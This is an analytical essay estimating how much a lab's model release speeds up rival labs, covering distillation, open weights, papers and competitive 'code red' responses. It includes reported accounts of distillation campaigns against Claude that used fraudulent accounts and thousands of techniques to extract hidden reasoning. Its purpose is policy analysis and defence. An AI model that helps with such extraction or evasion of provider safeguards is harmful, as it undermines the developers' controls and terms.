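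While OpenAI kept its o1 results internal, no other lab released a comparable model, even though many wanted one. Several did within months of o1's release, which is fairly strong evidence that the release mattered. Another explanation is that base models had only just become good enough, in which case several labs would have succeeded at about that time whatever OpenAI did. DeepSeek's trouble with small models supports this explanation.

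DeepSeek clearly had the idea and a suitable algorithm before o1, but nobody has published good evidence of how strongly its managers believed in them. Daya Guo, one of R1's lead researchers, said the last stage of training took two to three weeks (Zhang, 2025, *DeepSeek Researcher Predicts Significant Progress in 2025*). R1 also needed the V3 base model, but o1 probably did little to speed that up, since DeepSeek was building V3 as a general-purpose model anyway. If so, o1 saved at most the time DeepSeek would otherwise have waited between finishing its base model and training it to reason. A saving of a few weeks or months seems more plausible than a year, but o1 may also have saved no time.

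### The objection that "others would have done it anyway"

Some people who worry about an AI race distrust the argument that "others would have done it anyway." They object that no one can observe what would have happened without the release, so no one can be nearly as certain as the argument requires. A lab that wants to release a model also has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals are close behind.

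Using a range of dates partly answers this objection. In the first worked example, the rival was most likely to arrive in month 2, and a lab that considered only that date would conclude that its release had no effect. Over half of the expected gain, 0.8 of the 1.4 months, comes from the 20 percent chance that the rival was a year away. If the lab is slightly overconfident that the rival is close, and the true probabilities are 0.4 for month 2 and 0.3 for month 12, the expected gain rises to 1.8 months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely the lab thinks it is that its rivals are further behind than they look.

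The critics also object that each new entrant draws in others, and R1 did have many followers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Epoch AI says that several Chinese labs began releasing open-weight models after R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its commitment to closed models. If o1 sped up R1, it indirectly sped up these labs too.

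In the formula, such a chain spreads a gain to more labs but doesn't make the gain any longer. If o1 brought R1 forward by two months, a lab that was waiting to learn from R1 gains at most two months. The critics are right, however, that the formula holds D fixed, while a release that draws in new money and competitors, as Habryka feared ChatGPT had, can bring forward every lab's independent arrival date. A lab that expects this effect should estimate it separately and add it to the formula's result.

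### When several releases are each enough

Suppose rival B would reach a capability on its own at month 12 but needs only three months to absorb a public release. Lab A releases a model with that capability at month 0, and lab C independently releases a similar one at month 1. B reaches the capability at month 3.

With both releases, B arrived at month 3. Without A's release, B would have learned from C and arrived at month 4, so A's release saved B one month. Without C's release, B would still have arrived at month 3, so C's release saved B no time. Without either release, B would have arrived at month 12. Together the two releases saved B nine months, but their separate effects add up to only one month.

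Philosophers call this overdetermination, when an outcome has several causes and any one of them would have been enough. Each lab can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though B is nine months ahead of where it would have been if none of them had released. This will happen more often as more labs have the same insight.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each release adds over every order in which the releases could be counted. A adds nine months if it is counted first and one if it is counted second, for an average of five. C adds eight months if first and none if second, for an average of four, so the two shares now add up to nine.

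A shouldn't use its five-month share to decide whether to release, though dividing the delay this way may be a fair way to assign praise or blame. If C will release at month 1 regardless, A can delay B by only one month, however long it waits. If C would hold back as long as A did, A's restraint could delay B by up to nine months. A therefore needs to know how C would respond as well as how far along B is.

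## What informed rivals can still learn and take from a release

How long a rival takes to absorb a competitor's model release depends on what the rival still lacks. A lab that doubts its own idea needs proof that the idea works, while a lab that is sure of the idea but short of chips may get more from the new model's outputs than from that proof.

Anthropic accepts that it speeds up other developers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the reasons the company gave in its August 2026 risk report: other labs train on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own development, Anthropic's internal research spreads, and evidence of what is possible and profitable attracts investment. How much a rival gains from each of these depends on what it already has.

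### Proof that an approach works

According to Epoch AI, once one lab achieves a breakthrough, others realise that they can too and put more effort into trying. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954.

If a rival already has the idea, proof that it works matters most to the people who allocate the rival's chips. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $150 million if the approach works and nothing if it fails. The run is worth starting only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If a competitor's release raises everyone's estimate to 90 percent, a lab that had put the chance at 50 percent starts the run, while one that had put it at 80 percent was going ahead anyway. A lab that had put it at 5 percent changes its mind the most, but may need a year to hire the right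 people. The release could also deter a rival, because if coming second cuts the value of a successful model to less than about $111 million, the run is no longer worth the money even at 90 percent.

Google DeepMind's response to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI described in 2020, fits this pattern. Ben Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread among developers, asked DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving about it. Irving said his colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." Cottier could not tell how much of the push came from the published paper and how much from inside knowledge or the excitement that followed.

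A rival can also know that something works without knowing how to do it. For example, DeepSeek could not have learned from o1's success that tree search would fail. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to experiment.

Restricting access to the model doesn't keep rivals from learning that an approach works, since an announcement is enough. They may even find out before the announcement, because researchers gossip and change jobs. If a rival's managers heard from a reliable source in February that the approach works, they learn little from a launch in March.

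### Training on another lab's outputs

Distillation gives a rival something it can use directly. The lab whose model produces the outputs supplies the "teacher", and the model that learns from them is the "student". A typical campaign has five steps:

1. The rival collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the responses.
3. It discards bad responses, for example by running the code or checking the answers.
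4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and responses.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own.

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's response more probable. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

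Rivals can use a model's outputs for more than imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Labs can also have a model write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A rival that already understands reinforcement learning may find good tasks and graders scarcer than answers to imitate.

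### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem, such as 204, has just a few tokens to learn from and could memorise them. If the teacher model's reasoning is visible, the student may have thousands of tokens to learn from, including mistakes and the checks that caught them. For problems with checkable answers, an informed rival needs the teacher's final answers least, because it can already reward its own model for correct ones.

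DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is visible, gives an idea of how much a student model can learn this way. Epoch AI compiled the scores of several of Alibaba's Qwen models after they were trained on R1's outputs, including scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
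| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone reached 22.3 percent on AIME. The two 7-billion-parameter models had different starting points, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. The smallest student also did far worse than its teacher, which shows that there is a limit to how much a small model can learn from a larger one.

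Anthropic has tested more directly how much a model's reasoning helps those who train on it. It shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the "connector text" that Claude writes between uses of software tools. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company tested these defences by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

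Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one lab tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked. Labs would hardly go to this trouble if Claude's final answers were nearly as useful to them as its reasoning.

### How much rivals have taken

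Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. They count exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's response.

| Disclosed by Anthropic | Lab | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
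| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The labs in the February disclosure used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's campaign later peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Other American labs have had the same problem. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025 and that Google published an account in 2026. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

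These counts probably overstate how much training data the rivals collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges. Some of the growth since February may also reflect better detection.

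The agencies go further than Anthropic and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They say it significantly shortens development, but give no figure in months. Some of their details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. They list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 about a month before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the advisory is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but not a reliable guide to how much it contributed to R1.

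### How much time distillation saves

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a lab get close to frontier performance with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It admits that its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. People preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Labs may also tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would make the savings look larger than they are.

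Distillation may save a rival a lot of time even if the latest release contributes little of that saving. Suppose a training run would take a rival six months on its own chips without distillation. Distilling from models already available cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5, so the run takes 2.4 months. Using a newly released model raises the factor to three, and the run takes two months. Distillation then saves four months in total, but only 0.4 months of that, or about 12 days, comes from the new release.

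Rivals usually have other models to learn from. The agencies report that the Chinese companies drew on several American developers and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. But Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so MiniMax evidently thought the newer model was worth learning from. Because its pipeline was already running, MiniMax began collecting data almost at once, though it still had to train on that data.

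Blocking most of the traffic may remove much less of the benefit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than twice that amount, while a 99 percent cut would have left 1 billion. The R1 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a different teacher with fully visible reasoning, but it suggests that the difference between 90 and 99 percent matters a great deal.

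A frontier lab with an equally good reasoning model has little reason to distil from a competitor, because its own model can produce as much text as the lab wants, with all the reasoning included. Distillation would help only in areas where the competitor is clearly ahead.

### What weights and papers add

With open weights, a rival no longer needs accounts that the releasing lab can ban, and it can see all of the model's reasoning. It can also see the probability the model gives to every next token, which is more informative than the sampled token alone. Above all, a rival can continue training from the weights and skip pre-training. This helps a lot if the rival can't afford to train a comparable base model, but very little if it already has a better one.

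A paper saves a rival from testing methods that don't work. Suppose an informed rival has five candidate methods, one of which works, and needs three weeks to test each. On average, it finds the right one on the third test, after nine weeks. If a competitor's paper identifies the method, the rival needs only one test to confirm it and saves six weeks. A rival that has already narrowed the choice to two would have needed 4.5 weeks on average, so the paper saves it 1.5 weeks.

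Open releases can help the strongest labs as well as the weakest. DeepSeek published GRPO and a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts, and labs with more chips were free to use both. Epoch AI notes that some innovations save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. A small lab that publishes such a method may most help competitors that were already ahead of it.

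### How other developers fill the gaps

When a lab keeps its method secret, other developers may still publish enough of the missing pieces for a rival to rebuild it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". At first, only the lab that made the model has all the knowledge and resources to do so. Others then publish partial results, software and data, each of which makes the next attempt easier.

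GPT-3 is Cottier's main example. OpenAI described the model in a paper but did not publish its training software. NVIDIA had already published Megatron-LM, a training program for its own language model, and in 2021 researchers described how to use it efficiently at much larger scale. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the volunteer group EleutherAI all built on that code. In May 2022, Meta gave outside researchers access to the weights of OPT-175B, its own model of about the same size as GPT-3, so researchers who wanted a model like GPT-3 no longer had to train one.

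A cascade shortens the absorption time of a rival that lacks a particular piece, even if the releasing lab never reveals that piece. But not all of this effect is due to GPT-3. NVIDIA first published Megatron-LM in September 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and had its own reasons to improve software that runs on its chips. Some of the same tools would have appeared without GPT-3, and would have brought forward the rival's independent arrival date instead.

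Cottier found that the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was access to computing power, followed by expertise. Published code reduces the need for expertise, but a rival short of chips still has to get computing power elsewhere, as EleutherAI did when the cloud company CoreWeave donated it.

Distillation can also help rivals indirectly. If a lab trains on Claude's outputs and then publishes its own model's weights, others can learn from that model without using Claude. A releasing lab that counts only the rivals that query its own model will miss them.

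### Using the released model for research

A rival can also use a released model to write code and run experiments. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build its internal infrastructure and reinforcement learning tasks and to research model design. The US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

The time this saves depends on how much better the released model is than the best one the rival could use anyway. Let s₀ be the rival's research speed with its existing tools and s₁ its speed with the new model. If the rival would have had an equally good tool after G months without the release, then for any project that is still unfinished at that point:

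Months gained = G × (1 − s₀ / s₁)

The following example uses imaginary labs. Speed is relative to research without any AI.

| Rival lab | Speed without the release (s₀) | Speed with it (s₁) | Months until an equal tool (G) | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a stronger internal model | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Close competitor | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Follower | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 2.0 |

The follower's gain also falls to 0.2 months if another company already sells a model that would bring the follower's speed to 1.6 and will sell one as good as the new model in two months. A follower with few chips may gain even less, because its faster researchers will spend more time waiting for experiments to finish.

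A speed of 1.8 is an assumption, but it is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's statement that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. That statement compares Anthropic's tools with no AI at all. A rival that already uses good models would gain far less from switching to a slightly better one.

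Rivals can't use Anthropic's best research tool, an internal model called Model 2. The company uses it heavily for coding and producing data, and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the cause of research problems that the company has already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, thezvi reports. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has the same weights but more safeguards. Anthropic mentions "frontier LLM development safeguards" (LLM stands for large language model) in its system card, so outsiders may get less help with AI research from Fable 5 than Anthropic's staff do.

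CoBench may exaggerate Model 2's lead. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than its successor, and thezvi puts Model 2 only about a month ahead on Anthropic's broader capabilities index. Still, a lab with a model like Model 2 in-house would gain almost nothing from using a competitor's weaker release for research.

Anthropic's earlier evidence on the value of its models for research was weaker. For its February risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticized this evidence. The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance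 below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent.

METR also thought that Anthropic's wording might have made the model look less capable. Anthropic told staff that the survey would help it rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table's heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR found that the company had then counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also doubts, based on its own experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

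METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, mainly because of its own tests and the model's record since release. It also objected that AI can speed up research enormously without replacing researchers, which matters more for estimating a rival's gain. If a model did all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction, survey respondents could still say that it couldn't replace staff. A lab releasing a model would do better to measure how long the same research tasks take with the new model and with the best alternative already on sale.

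### Catching up and overtaking

Epoch AI describes three ways for a lab with much less computing power to keep up with the frontier. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or use their models, mainly through distillation. Only inventing better methods can take it past the leaders, because a lab that copies a method or imitates a model mostly gets what the leader already had, and the leader has moved on by the time it finishes.

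Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs will come up with new ideas faster than the leading labs, which can run more experiments and pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of chips does push smaller labs towards efficient designs and risky ideas, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But if every lab benefits equally from a new idea, it doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in computing power.

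Copying a release can still help a rival overtake the releasing lab if the rival has ideas of its own to add. Suppose lab A releases a model based on one good idea, and lab B has a different, unpublished idea. Once B copies A's idea, B has both ideas and A has only its own. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to pull ahead later. An informed rival is more likely to overtake in this way than a lab that only imitates, so the releasing lab should consider what else the rival has been working on.

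## How a release changes rivals' spending and schedules

A release can speed up a rival that learns nothing technical from it. The rival's managers may already know how to build a similar model but have put other projects first. When a competitor's product attracts millions of users, they may give the model more money and staff, or launch what they already have.

ChatGPT is close to a pure case of this. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, a few days after releasing a similar model, text-davinci-003, to developers through its API. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one user found the two about equally capable. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an effect mainly because it was easy for ordinary people to use and they hadn't noticed how far language models had come. Another user found ChatGPT much better at conversation than earlier models, so the technology may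 have contributed too. But a rival lab with developer access could have learned most of what ChatGPT revealed by using text-davinci-003.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten Google's search business. Google already knew that such chatbots were possible. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and in 2021 the company had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.

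Google also made changes that took longer to have an effect. In 2023 it merged its two AI divisions, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*). Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, returned full-time. By December 2023 the company had a new model, Gemini, that matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks.

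With Bard, Google mostly brought forward the launch of something it already had. The merger could have sped up its research for years, but nobody outside Google can say by how much, partly because the company might have merged the divisions anyway as training runs became more expensive.

### OpenAI's code reds

OpenAI responded similarly to DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases", meaning it would launch them sooner. OpenAI had little to learn from R1 about whether reasoning models work, because it had been building them since 2023.

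On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman announced that OpenAI had finished o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and would ship it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January, eleven days after R1 but on the schedule Altman had given, so R1 made little or no difference to the launch date.

OpenAI's reaction to Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025 is better documented. About two weeks after the release, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI put off work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Edwards's *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (2025). Altman also encouraged staff to change teams temporarily.

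OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that outside customers, including Zoom and the software company Box, had been testing the model for several weeks. OpenAI must therefore have trained it before the code red. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. OpenAI had an obvious interest in not seeming panicked, but its customers could have contradicted a false account of the testing dates. The code red may have moved the launch by days or weeks, but it can't have made OpenAI train the model sooner.

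Some of the code red was aimed at research. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that a big part of it was to speed up improvement in chosen areas of the models, according to Nolan (2025). OpenAI may also have learned something from Gemini 3. Google said that some of the model's gains came from pre-training, which many people in the industry thought could produce little further improvement. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than its older models. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 was evidence that OpenAI's own methods were at fault, so the release probably gave OpenAI new information as well as changing its priorities.

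Code reds are fairly routine at OpenAI. It called earlier ones in response to competitors including DeepSeek and Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the company's research chief, Mark Chen, describes them as a way to focus effort on one topic. Windows Central reports that Altman expects one or perhaps two a year and said they have usually lasted six or eight weeks. Altman also thought Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than the company had feared.

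If a code red raises the research labour on ChatGPT's models by half for eight weeks, OpenAI would gain roughly 13 days of progress in that area, based on these figures and Cotra's square-root rule. Two such episodes a year would add up to less than a month.

When a lab responds to a rival's release, most of the extra people and chips come from its other projects. After Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI postponed work on autonomous agents to improve ChatGPT. Many people who worry about AI consider agents the more dangerous of the two, so the release may have slowed the work at OpenAI that concerns them most.

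### Launching sooner and researching faster

A rival lab can react to a release in several ways, which have different effects on what the public can use and what the lab can do internally.

| Rival's reaction | Models the public can use | The rival's internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a finished model early | Better models sooner | Little change |
| Moves staff and chips between projects | Some products sooner, others later | Faster in one area, slower in another |
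| Raises its total budget | No immediate change | Faster once the new staff and chips arrive |

An early launch can still affect research indirectly. It brings in revenue and user feedback sooner, but it also takes up chips. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it couldn't serve them all. Chips used to serve customers aren't available for experiments, so a popular release can slow its developer's research.

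Labs often have improvements they haven't yet released. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain why in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using a mathematical model of competing AI developers. Each release has a fixed cost for testing and setup, and a tiny improvement wins few customers, so a developer saves up improvements until they are worth a launch. A lab partway through this cycle when a competitor launches has improvements it could release early.

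A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which scored higher on a leading index of AI capability. Some commentators took this as a sign that American labs keep trained models in reserve to respond to rivals' releases. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the timing is consistent with this but that no public evidence confirms it.

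Timing alone is very weak evidence that one release prompted another, because labs release models so often. Zhang and colleagues followed the leading models of four developers and counted between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better models by competitors during each model's life. That is more than one every two weeks, so almost any launch will come that close to a competitor's, whether or not it is a reaction.

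Budget increases are even harder to trace back to a release. A lab that decides in March to buy more chips may not have them running until the following year, when outsiders have little reason to connect them with the launch that prompted the order. People may therefore be least likely to notice a release's largest effects on spending.

### How many weeks ChatGPT saved

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Habryka and Christiano estimated how much it had sped up AI. They were guessing, but they explained enough of their reasoning for others to check it.

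Habryka treated ChatGPT's effects on Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's valuation as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that people could make similar claims about GPT-3, the Transformer, Google's leadership and Microsoft's willingness to invest, and that effects of that size would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

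Habryka replied with a calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be about $200–500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, depending on market conditions and on which products succeed.
3. About half of that variation depends on products, which makes $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of the part that depends on products.

Habryka thought that share was reasonable for the most successful AI product up to then. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and was willing to accept $10 billion out of so large a total, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, Christiano estimated that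 not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much of the new money to go straight into building AGI, and so guessed that each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which raised the expected speedup.

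#### Checking the steps

The total of $200–500 billion looks too high. Even in 2025, after two more years of rapid growth, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $325 billion on buildings and equipment, according to Zhang and colleagues, and not all of that was for AI. A commenter at the time guessed that the big technology companies would invest a total of about $50 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be 20 percent of that, and at Christiano's rate of roughly half a week for each percent, the gain would be 8 to 10 weeks. This would put Christiano's estimate within Habryka's range without any multiplier. However, Habryka used a very broad definition of investment to reach $10 billion, and a narrower one would reduce that figure too.

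Christiano's conversion from money to time is reasonable. If research speeds up in proportion to spending, a 2 to 5 percent increase in spending saves 1 to 2.6 weeks over a year. If it speeds up with the square root of spending, the same increase saves 0.5 to 1.3 weeks. Christiano's estimate of "less than a week" for a single year falls mostly within this second range. A lasting increase would save more time each year.

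Habryka's multiplier doesn't fully explain the difference between the two estimates. Multiplying 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, so Habryka must have relied on the small chance of a much larger effect to reach 16 weeks. The multiplier came from an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, and Habryka admitted being very unsure of it. The assumption that the money would be unusually well aimed was probably right, since Google went on to build Gemini, a frontier model.

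Neither of them mentioned that the speedup is also limited by the wait for the next release that would have had the same effect. Christiano expected that release to be GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT sped rivals up by the full 15 weeks only if every relevant decision was made 15 weeks earlier than it would otherwise have been. The speedup could be larger only if ChatGPT did something that GPT-4 would not have done, such as drawing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

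#### Can the effects add up to more than the total?

Christiano's objection about variation contained a mistake, which Christiano later pointed out in Habryka's defence. When many independent factors affect investment, their variances add, but the sizes of their effects do not. If 100 such factors each push investment up or down by $10 billion, some of the pushes cancel out, and the typical total swing (the standard deviation) is √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. A hundred events could therefore each have had a $10 billion effect without contradicting the data. Habryka accepted the correction.

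Another commenter gave a simpler reason why separate effects can exceed the total. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, the company's whole value depends on each of them, so their separate effects add up to twice that value. But when several releases are each enough to inform a rival, their separate effects add up to less than their joint effect. The total variation in investment can still rule out extreme claims about one release. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, one chatbot is unlikely to have added $500 billion.

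Christiano's range seems the better estimate of how much time ChatGPT saved by bringing investment forward. Habryka's is more plausible if ChatGPT added lasting competitors. Habryka later raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after learning that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Both ranges describe progress towards AGI across the whole field, so they don't show how much time Google or any other single lab gained. They also date from early 2023. ChatGPT surprised investors who had paid little attention to language models, and few such investors are left.

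### What OpenAI asked forecasters about GPT-4

Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict how the launch would affect rival labs. The system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a section on "acceleration risk", OpenAI's worry that the launch would contribute to a race in which labs lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to GPT-4's launch timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research, testing and improvements, and it released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

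If the forecasters were right that a quieter launch would speed up rivals less, then some of the acceleration comes from public attention alone, since rivals get the same model to study either way. OpenAI added that a quiet launch may do little to reduce the acceleration when a capability is new and easy for people to try. It said it had learned this from recent launches, which probably included ChatGPT, which it had introduced modestly as a "research preview".

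OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand for competing products there. Revenue from that demand can pay for a rival's research even if the rival learns nothing from the model itself.

OpenAI reported the direction of the effect the forecasters expected but not its size, so readers can't tell whether waiting six months would have held rivals back by five days or five months. It also didn't publish how many forecasters took part, what indicators they used, or what probabilities they gave. OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. The exercise still shows that a lab can ask forecasters about a release's effect on rivals while it can still change the launch date.

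### Whether quick copying weakens the race

Some people expect releases to slow the race. Labs spend heavily on better models because being ahead is profitable, and it is less profitable if competitors can catch up in a few weeks.

A free release can reduce how much a rival gains from improving its own model. Suppose a free open-weight model is worth $10 a month to a customer and lab A's model is worth $30, so lab A can charge up to $20. If lab A builds a better model worth $40, it can charge up to $30, and the upgrade earns it an extra $10. If someone then releases a free model worth $35, lab A can't charge anything for its old model, and the upgrade would add only $5, half as much as before.

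If the new free model is worth only $25, however, lab A can charge $5 for its old model and $15 for the upgrade. The upgrade still earns an extra $10, so lab A has as much reason to build it as before. A free release weakens lab A's incentive only when it is better than the model lab A already sells. Even then, a company about to lose all its revenue may work harder for the remaining $5 than it did for the original $10. The argument also doesn't apply to governments that want AI for military or political reasons, because they don't depend on what customers will pay.

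#### How long a lead lasts

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly models lose customers. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between many labs' models by changing one line of code. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other labs took about four-fifths of the lost share.

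They also estimated how much a lab gains by improving its model. When a rival's model gets better, a lab gains less from improving its own, as long as its model has less than about 68 percent of the market. The largest share in their data was 47 percent. Their calculations imply that labs invest less in capability than would be best for labs and customers together, but the calculations don't count any danger from the models.

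The same data help explain why labs race. A further improvement may earn less than it used to, but a lab that stops improving loses nearly all its share within a year. OpenRouter's data probably overstate this pressure, because its customers switch easily and large companies with long contracts mostly buy elsewhere.

#### A model in which openness ends the race

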